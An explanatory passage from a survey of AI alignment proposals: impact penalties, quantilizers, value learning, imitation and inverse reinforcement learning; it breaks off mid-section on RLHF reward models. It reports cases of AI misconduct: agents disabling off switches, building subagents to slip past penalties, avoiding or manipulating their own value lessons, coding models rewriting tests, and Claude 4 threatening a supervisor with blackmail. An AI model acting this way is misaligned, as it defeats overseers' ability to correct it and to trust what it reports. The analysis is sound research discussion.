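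Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using random auxiliary goals. All the agents in the table could plan ahead except the ordinary one, which learned by trial and error.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Full penalty | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
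| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back where it will break | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off switch is the most relevant test for the argument about AI. An agent that learned the full penalty by trial and error, without planning ahead, failed it too. The formula compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step. Since the agent could still disable the switch after that step, the penalty is too small. In a simple version, it is 1 when it should be 250. The planning agent passed because it compared the results several steps later.

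These worlds had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a game with billions of states, in which agents earn rewards for building or removing patterns of cells and can damage other patterns on the way. On the best of four tasks, an agent with a single auxiliary goal earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When λ was large enough, the agent stopped moving.

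### How the penalty fails

Choosing λ is therefore difficult. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method offers no principled way to choose it and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

The method also needs a safe way of doing nothing. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Turner said that such methods would have a lot of trouble where an agent must quickly make choices it can't reverse. An AI landing an aeroplane is one example. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a subtler case from a paper by Krakovna and others. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Doing nothing would let the vase break, so saving it counts as a change, and the method penalises the agent for shutting the door.

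A cleverer agent might get round the penalty by building another agent. Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* argues that in many circumstances the first agent could do this without triggering the penalty, and that the new agent could then become very powerful. The penalty formula measures only what the first agent could achieve. If the new agent refuses to help with the auxiliary goals, the first agent's measured abilities can stay the same while the world changes completely. Small grid worlds can't show how serious this problem is, because agents in them can't build other agents.

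### The right amount of optimisation

The finding of Marklund and colleagues that an AI with limited capabilities can be useful even with a poor proxy comes from a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. They suppose that the AI chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

β × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ gives equal probability to every policy that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or about people's preferences. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as P moves away from P₀. The number β is the optimisation pressure. When β is zero, the AI picks a policy at random from P₀ and gets the contemporary value, like the untrained robot lying on the floor. As β grows, the AI approaches a full maximiser.

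The theorem is that, however few bits of information about people's preferences the proxy can contain, some proxy and some positive β do better than the contemporary value. It assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in how good they really are. Without that chance, there would be nothing to gain by choosing between them.

Suppose, for example, that P₀ contains 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 are useless, with a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Another 499 are helpful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.1. The last is disastrous, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

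| Optimisation pressure β | Chance of disaster | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.074 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.055 |
| 5 | 23% | −0.151 |
| 10 | 98% | −0.976 |

A little pressure moves the AI from useless policies to helpful ones, but more pressure mostly moves it from those to the disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would do better than any row in this table, with an expected true reward of 0.098 and a 0.2% chance of disaster, because its choice doesn't depend on how much higher the disaster scores.

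But the theorem shows only that a good setting exists, not where it is, and the improvement may be tiny. In the example, the proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so anyone watching only the proxy would keep increasing the pressure. They would need another measure of how well things were going, and it would have to reveal the danger before the disaster.

Developers already use rough versions of such limits. Marklund and colleagues mention keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, and stopping training early. They say both methods also limit how much value the AI can produce.

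### Who would set the limit

That drawback gives developers a reason to loosen the limit. On AXRP, Turner imagined an AI with a knob for how much impact it may have, and expected competing firms to turn it "a little bit more" until somebody went too far. Even if ten careful firms set their limits independently, and each has a 5% chance of setting its limit dangerously high, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

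Competition can sometimes favour safety. A coding agent that rewrites the tests is a worse product, so its developer has a commercial reason to limit how hard it pursues its score. This incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders or comes long after the sale, as it might with a slowly growing risk of blackouts. A regulator or an agreement between firms could set a common limit for such cases, but someone would have to check that firms complied, and a firm could get round a limit on one system by running many copies.

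Turner also doubted that impact limits address the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its designers specified. A penalty in the training objective restrains the finished system only if training has made the penalty part of the system's goal. A quantilizer that really draws from a trusted distribution avoids some of this difficulty, because the limit is part of how it chooses actions. But its designers must find a source of behaviour they can trust, and for most tasks the obvious source is what people actually do.

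## The proposal that AI should learn human values

A quantilizer uses human behaviour as a source of actions to choose from, whereas an AI that learns values uses it as evidence about what people want. The value-learning AI then looks for the best way to achieve what they want, including ways no person would have thought of. Proponents hope that people won't need to limit how hard this AI pursues its objective, because it will have the same objective as they do.

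### Dewey's agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that doesn't start with a single utility function. It has a set of candidates and a rule for how probable each one is, given everything the agent has seen and done. It picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

Here h is a complete history of what the agent observes and does, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now. U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given all the evidence in h. The inner sum averages a history's utility across the candidates, and the outer sum averages the result over histories.

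A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer, either at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to the customer wanting it at work. A delivery is worth 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. Asking the customer first reduces the value by 0.1 because the sandwich arrives late.

| Action | Customer wants it at work (60%) | Customer wants it at home (40%) | Expected utility |
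|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to work | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fly home | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then fly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drone asks. If it were already 95% sure about work, it would go straight there, because 0.95 is more than 0.9.

The drone has a reason to ask the customer because P(U | h) includes evidence the drone doesn't have yet. If it judged every future by its current probabilities, it would value a home delivery at only 0.4, even in a future where the customer had just requested one. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.42, less than the 0.6 for flying to work without asking, so the drone would do that instead.

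The formula gets all its values from the candidate utility functions and from the rule for what counts as evidence for each. Designers still have to supply both.

### The case for learning

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asks how people could build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. Russell bases his answer in *Human Compatible* on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The principles are guidance for designers, not rules to program into the machine.

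1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The case for building AI that learns human values depends on three claims: that people's values are too complex to write down, that people's behaviour is evidence of what they value, and that an AI that is uncertain about those values has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

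Soares supports the first claim with two objectives that researchers had seriously suggested. Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that a machine would become curious and creative if it sought out data with new patterns it could quickly learn. Soares points out that the machine could do this by building devices that encrypt very regular data, watching the apparently random output, and then revealing the key to itself. Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then having a machine produce as much of this happiness as it could. That machine would do best by making vast numbers of cheap puppets that look happy. If its designers insisted on real people, it might drug those people, and if the designers banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

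Soares argues for learning values by comparing the problem to recognising a cat in a video, which nobody can write down a rule for but programs learn to do from examples. This is a good reason to prefer learning to writing rules by hand, but it doesn't show that the AI will learn the right thing. In a well-known parable that Soares retells, a program learned to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden in them. It failed on new pictures because all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days, and it had only learned to tell how bright a picture was. Similarly, an AI given examples of happy people rated highly and suffering people rated poorly could learn to value happiness, or it could learn to value anything human-shaped that looks happy. An example of a smiling puppet with a low rating would help rule out the second possibility, but few people would think to include one.

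The AI's model of the world may also change after it has learned its values. Soares imagines programmers who train a machine to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine later adopts a better theory of physics, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't find anything called an atom in the new theory, it will rate nearly every future as equally worthless.

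The claim that behaviour is evidence of people's values is close to common sense, though people make mistakes and their intentions are often unclear. The drone example illustrates the claim about asking, and researchers have proved versions of that claim for simple games between a person and a robot. All these arguments assume that the person's answers are informative and that asking isn't too burdensome.

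### Learning once or learning throughout

An AI that is uncertain about human values has a reason to ask about them only if it can get more information. If the drone couldn't, it would behave like a drone with a fixed objective that assigns 0.6 to a delivery to work and 0.4 to a delivery home. Russell points out that designers can replace uncertain values with their average when the uncertainty can't be resolved, but not when more evidence may arrive. In his view, the main difference between the old and new models of AI is that a machine in the new model keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs.

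Some versions of value learning do not have this feature. *Value Learning*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, uses "ambitious value learning" to mean trying to give an AI the correct utility function, which the AI could then simply maximise. One of the posts, *What is ambitious value learning?*, lists practical problems with this approach. For example, the AI might act before it had finished learning, or the function might stop being valid in unfamiliar situations.

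The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues applies to any objective, learned or handwritten, that people fix before the AI finds out how its environment works. This is a direct problem for the proposal if the AI learns human values only once.

The theorem doesn't cover an AI that keeps learning, because its proof requires that the proxy contain no information about the environment beyond what is already in people's true preferences. An AI that explores first and then asks about what it finds breaks this condition, and may need far less information from people. Suppose each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, and one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Designers who rank outcomes in advance need to list about a million safe ones, at about 10 bits each, or about 10 million bits in total. If the AI already knows what is attainable, it can describe one attainable outcome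 after another until people approve of one. On average, this takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, or 1,000 bits.

Marklund and colleagues also expect continual learning to help, because people can comment on what the AI does, the AI can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn what people want from the environment itself. But people have to be able to recognise bad outcomes. Electricity grid managers might approve a plan that promises fewer outages without realising that the AI will achieve this by disabling safety shutdowns. The AI also has to ask before it does anything irreversible. Between updates it acts on its current estimate of what people want, so correcting its objective daily would not be enough if it could cause a catastrophe within hours.

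The AI's goals must also favour continued learning. Soares describes a system that gives a high score to a world full of smiling puppets and is able to delete the part of itself that learns. It predicts that more training would lower that score and lead it to make fewer puppets, so by its present standards, deleting that part is the best thing to do. Dewey's agent, by contrast, treats future lessons as evidence about what it is already trying to achieve. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, compares this with wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs, which gives you no reason to avoid finding out.

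### When a learner steers its own lessons

Even an agent that follows Dewey's formula may prefer not to find out which values are right. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has inferred from its observations that its programmers would say "cake" if asked.

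If the AI asks whether cake or death is right, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give each a 50% probability of being right, so causing three deaths has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would score higher if somebody confirmed that cake was right. To get that answer, it might ask leading questions, wait until people were tired, choose whom to ask, or offer bribes.

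The fault lies in the rule for updating the probabilities. An agent that knows what the answer will be should already believe it. Armstrong therefore requires that, for every utility function U and action a,

E[P(U) after a] = P(U) now

This means an action can change the agent's opinion, but not in a direction the agent could have predicted. Armstrong calls this requirement "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that met it would already be certain about cake, and would bake one whether or not it asked.

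Satisfying the equation isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing (cake or death) or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. A reliable source offers to tell it that the right choice is the harder one. After hearing this, the agent would still think cake and death equally likely to be the right choice, so the equation holds. But it expects to score 1.5 if it stays ignorant and only 1 if it listens, so it refuses to listen. To prevent this, the equation must also hold given any further fact, such as which option is easier. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger requirement, and suspects the requirement may be too strict to be useful.

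As an alternative, Armstrong suggests an agent that switches from one utility function to another when it receives a signal, and is compensated for the difference in expected utility. Suppose it expects 10 units of utility if it keeps making paperclips and 4 if it switches to cakes. When it switches, it receives a constant 6 units, so it gains nothing by resisting or hastening the change. But the agent doesn't care at all about its future goals. The day before the switch, it would burn all the flour to make one more paperclip. It also has no particular reason to keep the mechanism that receives the signal working.

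A learner could also change the people it learns from. Soares notes that an AI may get better results by making its operators easier to please, and that designers can't simply forbid it to influence the operators, because every question it asks has some influence. Russell argues that the algorithms that choose posts on social media already learn to make users more predictable, since it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on.

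To meet Armstrong's requirement, designers would have to define the right answer as something the AI can't affect, such as what people wanted before it arrived. But such an AI would ignore people who later changed their minds for good reasons. An AI that instead accepted every change of mind would have a reason to cause changes that made its goal easier to achieve. The AI therefore needs a way to tell education from manipulation, and how to do that is itself a question about values.

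### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Some of the examples in this literature may seem out of date, because language models can already explain what is wrong with a world full of smiling puppets. For this reason, Thorstad doubts that developers will make catastrophic mistakes about an AI's goals, and cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stressed in 2023 that this understanding makes language models much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. Thorstad adds that any current language model could explain the mistake of a simple program that learned to collect keys when it was meant to open chests.

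Soares had already given the standard reply. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that they should give up contraception. They understand what natural selection favoured without adopting it as their own goal. Cohen and Hutter make the same point about reinforcement learners in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A reinforcement learner may be able to work out what people want, but it chooses its actions to obtain reward.

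Both sides are partly right. Language models have made one part of value learning much easier, since an AI can now form a reasonable idea of what people care about without anyone having to list it. However, coding models still rewrite tests to make their programs pass, even though they can presumably explain why a programmer shouldn't. Claude 4 probably also knew that blackmail is wrong when it threatened its supervisor. Later training reduced such behaviour, which gives some reason for optimism, because it made the models act more in line with what they already seemed to know. It is much less certain that such training would work on a system with strong reasons of its own to appear well behaved.

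### Imitating people instead

An AI could also imitate people without having a theory of human values. Cohen and Hutter argue that a highly advanced system trained to imitate humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation.

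Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that this could go wrong. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so the system might learn the simpler one by mistake. They answer that the system has to fit all its data, and that people never take over the world just to make sure they finish a job. Another argument is that a hidden part of the system might have its own goal, imitate people faithfully during training, and pursue that goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would contribute only its approval of the imitation during training, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They admit that this reply is "not a knockdown argument".

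Imitation gives up much of what people hope to get from advanced AI. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, an imitator learns to prescribe it too, while a value learner should infer that the doctor wanted the patient to recover and look for the right drug. Marklund and colleagues note that the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this requires rewarding it for results.

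The safety argument also applies only to systems that purely imitate, and language models stop doing so once developers use reinforcement learning to improve their results. No individual has ever controlled the world, but this is weaker evidence about what even a faithful imitator would do, because no person has ever been able to run a million fast copies of themselves.

### What to learn, and from whom

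A value learner needs a definition of human values. The simplest is whatever people choose, but Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that the same choice may express a deep moral commitment, a whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the AI. Collecting more records of choices doesn't settle which of these the AI ought to respect.

People also make choices based on false information. Soares imagines an operator who asks an AI to take a friend into hiding. The AI could do so, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. An operator who believes the report may prefer what they see in the second case, but would be horrified to learn the truth.

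One proposal is that an AI should learn what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. The AI would then have to predict how people would respond to new arguments, and a powerful search for persuasive arguments might find some that convert people to a cult. Soares notes that asking people whether an argument was good doesn't solve this, because someone who has just read an extremely persuasive bad argument is in no position to judge it.

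Even informed preferences can be cruel. Russell lists the preferences of evil people as an open problem, along with the wish to have more than others. If someone enjoys other people's suffering, an AI can learn this from their behaviour. Giving that preference no weight requires a moral rule, which the designers have to get from a source other than that person's behaviour.

Value learning also requires deciding whose values count. Soares warns that a very small group of people might control the first superintelligent systems, and asks whether an AI should also consider children, animals, and past and future people. Even with two adults, there is no neutral way to add up preferences. Suppose Ann wants the window open and Ben wants it shut, and each scores their preferred option 1 and the other 0. The two options tie. Doubling Ben's scores would represent the same preferences, but shutting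 the window would then have the higher total. An AI can't learn which scale to use from behaviour alone, so it needs a further principle for comparing people, such as giving everyone's strongest preference the same weight.

### Whether values form a utility function

Dewey assumes that one of the agent's candidate utility functions is right. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that none of them can be, because values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale. If some conflicts between values have no correct answer, any utility function will still rank the options as if there were one. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses impossibility theorems in ethics to reach a similar conclusion, and argues that an AI with general intelligence should not have a utility function.

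If Berlin is right, averaging over candidates is a poor way to handle these conflicts. The drone's 60% is an estimate of a fact about where the customer wants the sandwich. But giving liberty a 60% chance of being the correct value would treat a conflict between two real goods as though one of them were a mistake.

One reply is to keep several objectives and rule out only options that are worse than some alternative on every objective. Spizzirri accepts that this describes plural values better, but objects that the AI must still choose one of the remaining options. It can use hidden weights, which put the objectives back on a common scale. It can choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks abandons the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask people every time, which would be impractical.

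The objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong. Someone who keeps the wedding album instead of the Fabergé egg need not think the album is worth more, and hasn't abandoned their values by choosing it. An AI can make the same kind of choice if it avoids options that people's values clearly exclude. It can also leave the most important choices to people without consulting them about everything. Berlin's view is therefore a better objection to a single utility function than to learning from people.

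Spizzirri mainly objects to fixing values and then no longer revising them. Fixed values may be acceptable for a limited tool under supervision, but a powerful AI changes the world in which people formed those values. For example, an AI that has learned to get people's consent might build so much emotional rapport with them that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Its training would not have distinguished this kind of consent from the ordinary kind.

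Spizzirri counts Russell's approach among those with this problem, although Russell's machine keeps learning. The criticism is fair if the machine has a fixed list of candidate values, because no amount of evidence can lead it to a value that isn't on the list. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks designers to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference, so that in principle none is ruled out from the start. But with so many candidates, almost any behaviour fits very many of them, so the machine needs strong assumptions about how people's actions reflect what they want.

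## Inferring values from behaviour

People who want different things can behave in the same way. A guest who leaves a party early may be bored, or may be sorry to go but have a train to catch. Researchers have studied how to tell such cases apart for more than 25 years, mostly under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

### Working backwards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual task by inferring a reward function from a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied this problem for an agent that behaves optimally in a Markov decision process. They suggested it could help machines learn skills by watching experts, and help researchers find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

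A reward function is often a shorter description of the expert's behaviour than a list of actions to copy, and it remains more useful when the environment changes. Suppose a driver always turns left at the bridge to reach the hospital. If the bridge closes, a machine that knows the destination can still look for another route, while one that only copies the driver's turns cannot.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. If every step is worth the same amount, whether 0 or 7, all policies earn the same total, so the driver's route is optimal and so is every other route. At the opposite extreme, Shah's construction gives 1 point for each action the driver took.

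Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each step never changes which of two policies is better. A less obvious case is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and define a new reward function:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's Φ when it enters that state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole sequence of states these amounts cancel, except for the Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change. So a driver who only wants to reach the hospital behaves exactly like one who also likes driving onto the bridge and equally dislikes driving off it.

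Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, and linear programming, a standard technique, can find the answer efficiently. But it is only a rule of thumb, since nothing in the driver's behaviour shows that their preferences are strong. Watching the driver in other environments also helps. If the bridge closes and the driver takes a ferry to the hospital, we can infer that they weren't making the trip for the view from the bridge. Both methods assume that the driver never makes a mistake.

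### A model that allows for mistakes

Most later work assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the noisy-choice model, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β × utility):

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b))

The sum covers all the options b. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they nearly always pick the best option. For choices with later consequences, u(a) is the highest discounted sum of rewards the person could expect after choosing a. A closely related model assumes that people maximise reward while also acting as randomly as they can. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

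Suppose β is 2 and an observer has two hypotheses about someone choosing between A and B. Either A is worth 1 to the person and B is worth 0, or the reverse. The person chooses A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, under the first hypothesis and about 0.12 under the second. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 7.4.

| Choices so far | Probability that the person prefers A |
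|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A | 0.88 |
| A, A | 0.98 |
| A, A, B | 0.88 |

One choice of B only makes the observer somewhat less confident that A is better. An observer who assumed that people never make mistakes would have to reject both hypotheses at that point. The choices of someone who never errs would also show only that A is better, whereas the frequency of mistakes shows how much better, if the observer knows β. Here the person chooses A 88% of the time because the gap is 1, and would choose it 98% of the time if the gap were 2.

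The model treats mistakes as independent, so it infers the wrong preferences for anyone who keeps making the same one. Suppose a smoker would rather quit but gives in five days in a row. With the numbers above, the observer would become more than 99.99% sure that the smoker prefers to smoke.

A stranger problem appears if β can be negative, which means that the person tends to choose the worse option.

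| Person | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Prefers A, β = 2 | 0.88 |
| Prefers B, β = 2 | 0.12 |
| Prefers A, β = −2 | 0.12 |
| Prefers B, β = −2 | 0.88 |

The people in the first and last rows have opposite values but make the same choices. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, no number of observed choices will change that. Few people consistently choose against their own values, but the observer can't learn this from the choices alone and has to know it already.

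### Separating values from errors of reasoning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly and is looking for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

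Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer therefore learns nothing about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy an AI in this position follows, it can't rule out a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

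When too many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the person's policy in one more short step, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But it takes only a few extra lines of code to turn the policy into any of these explanations:

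- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing.
- The person always chooses the worst option and hates everything they do.

These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available for anyone's behaviour. A believable explanation must specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes much more information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to state the size of this effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.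 Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about the extra information as a conjecture, because nobody can measure the complexity of a believable explanation without having one.

The argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The reversed pair is only slightly more complex to describe, so a preference for simplicity can't separate a sensible account of someone's values from its opposite. An AI that thought the two equally likely would expect zero utility from every action, because the gains under one would cancel the losses under the other, and so it would have no reason to prefer curing people to poisoning them.

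The argument does depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character, but they would need to know the correct pair first.

### What could narrow the candidates

Every day, people work out what others want, so the problem must be solvable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this ability to shared "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They conclude that designers would have to give an AI some of these assumptions, because it can't derive them from observation alone.

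The modest assumption that β is positive is enough to rule out the reversed person in the example. It doesn't help with the smoker, because there the observer has to decide whether giving in was a mistake. Designers can build in known human biases, such as short-sighted planning, and have the AI estimate a person's biases and preferences together. Learning the biases from scratch is much harder. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite researchers who tried to learn them from behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

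Another kind of assumption limits what people can want. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of the values that matter in some setting, then uses algorithms to learn what each value means there and how much weight each person gives it. The paper tests the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The driving task was harder in one respect because the values were correlated. When the fastest route is also the cheapest, choosing it reveals little about whether the driver cares more about time or money.

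An observer could also look at what happens in the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who could read her reasoning could tell her motive, provided they knew which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

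What people say is easier to observe. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is also behaviour, and a fully reversed person would say the opposite of what they meant. But once an AI assumes that people mostly mean what they say, it can learn from them which of their actions they regard as mistakes. The smoker's complaints about failing to quit can then outweigh the five cigarettes as evidence of what the smoker wants. This reply is much stronger now than it was in 2017, because language models have learned from a huge number of such complaints. But people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

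An AI may not need to find the right candidate if the remaining ones agree about what to do. Burning down the smoker's house serves neither health nor pleasure, so the AI can rule it out without knowing which the smoker cares about most. This works only after other assumptions have removed the reversed candidates, which disagree with the originals about everything. Agreement also becomes less likely as the AI's options become more extreme. Candidates that agree about nearly everything in the smoker's present life could disagree completely about a drug that removed all cravings.

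### When the model of the person is wrong

Every practical model of human behaviour will be partly wrong. How much this matters depends on how much errors in the model distort the values inferred from it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to.

A model in which people always act optimally allows no departure from optimal behaviour. The noisy-choice model is more tolerant. Even if the observer uses the wrong positive value for β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, because β appears only in the product β × u and an error in it scales all the utilities by the same factor. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, it is enough that the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best ones most often.

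None of the standard models is robust to errors about the person's discount factor or about how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are exactly opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

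Potential shaping explains why. Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 1, or go home via a café. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 sees them go straight home and considers two explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for entering the café | Reward for leaving it | Value of café route if γ = 0.9 | Value of café route if γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't care about the café | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
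| They hate going in and love leaving | −36 | 40 | 0 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the explanations fit equally well. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.95, the second explanation makes the café route worth more than going straight home. An AI that adopted this explanation and then planned with the correct discount factor would send them to the café.

With a real discount factor of 0.901, the same reversal would require rewards of −1,800 and 2,000. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors partly because it allows some rewards to be far larger than others. A learner that favoured moderate rewards would be unlikely to infer such extreme ones. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true one.

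They also show that small errors about what people do can reverse the inferred preferences in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward. The simplest example is a person who barely cares whether they get A or B. If β is 2 and the utilities differ by only 0.01, someone who prefers A chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers B chooses A 49.5% of the time. Getting this person's preference backwards would do them very little harm, but the theorem also covers reward functions of a fixed overall size.

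More ordinary errors can also mislead an observer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without noticing one further away. An observer using the noisy-choice model would conclude that the distant reward can't be much better. In these simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

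Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, and compare the true parameters θ* with the inferred ones θ̂. Under one main condition, they prove that

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π* ‖ π̂)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the parameters. On the right, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices, π*, and the model's predictions, π̂, averaged over the situations the person meets. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. The constant c comes from the condition, which roughly requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla.

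Hong and colleagues also show that an observer can badly misjudge the values of a person who differs only slightly from its model. Their constructed example works only if the person is biased at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including tests with data from real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

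Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They add that two reward functions can have close values, such as 0.01 and −0.01, and still reward opposite behaviour.

For common human biases, the hopeful result is probably a better guide to how accurate the inferred rewards will be, but it is a poor guide to what a maximiser would do with them. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so they can't put a limit on the harm without knowing where the AI will act. A powerful AI is likely to seek out such situations because its objective gives them unusually high scores.

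### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a neural network, called a reward model, on people's comparisons of two answers. It gives each answer y a score r(y), on the assumption that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

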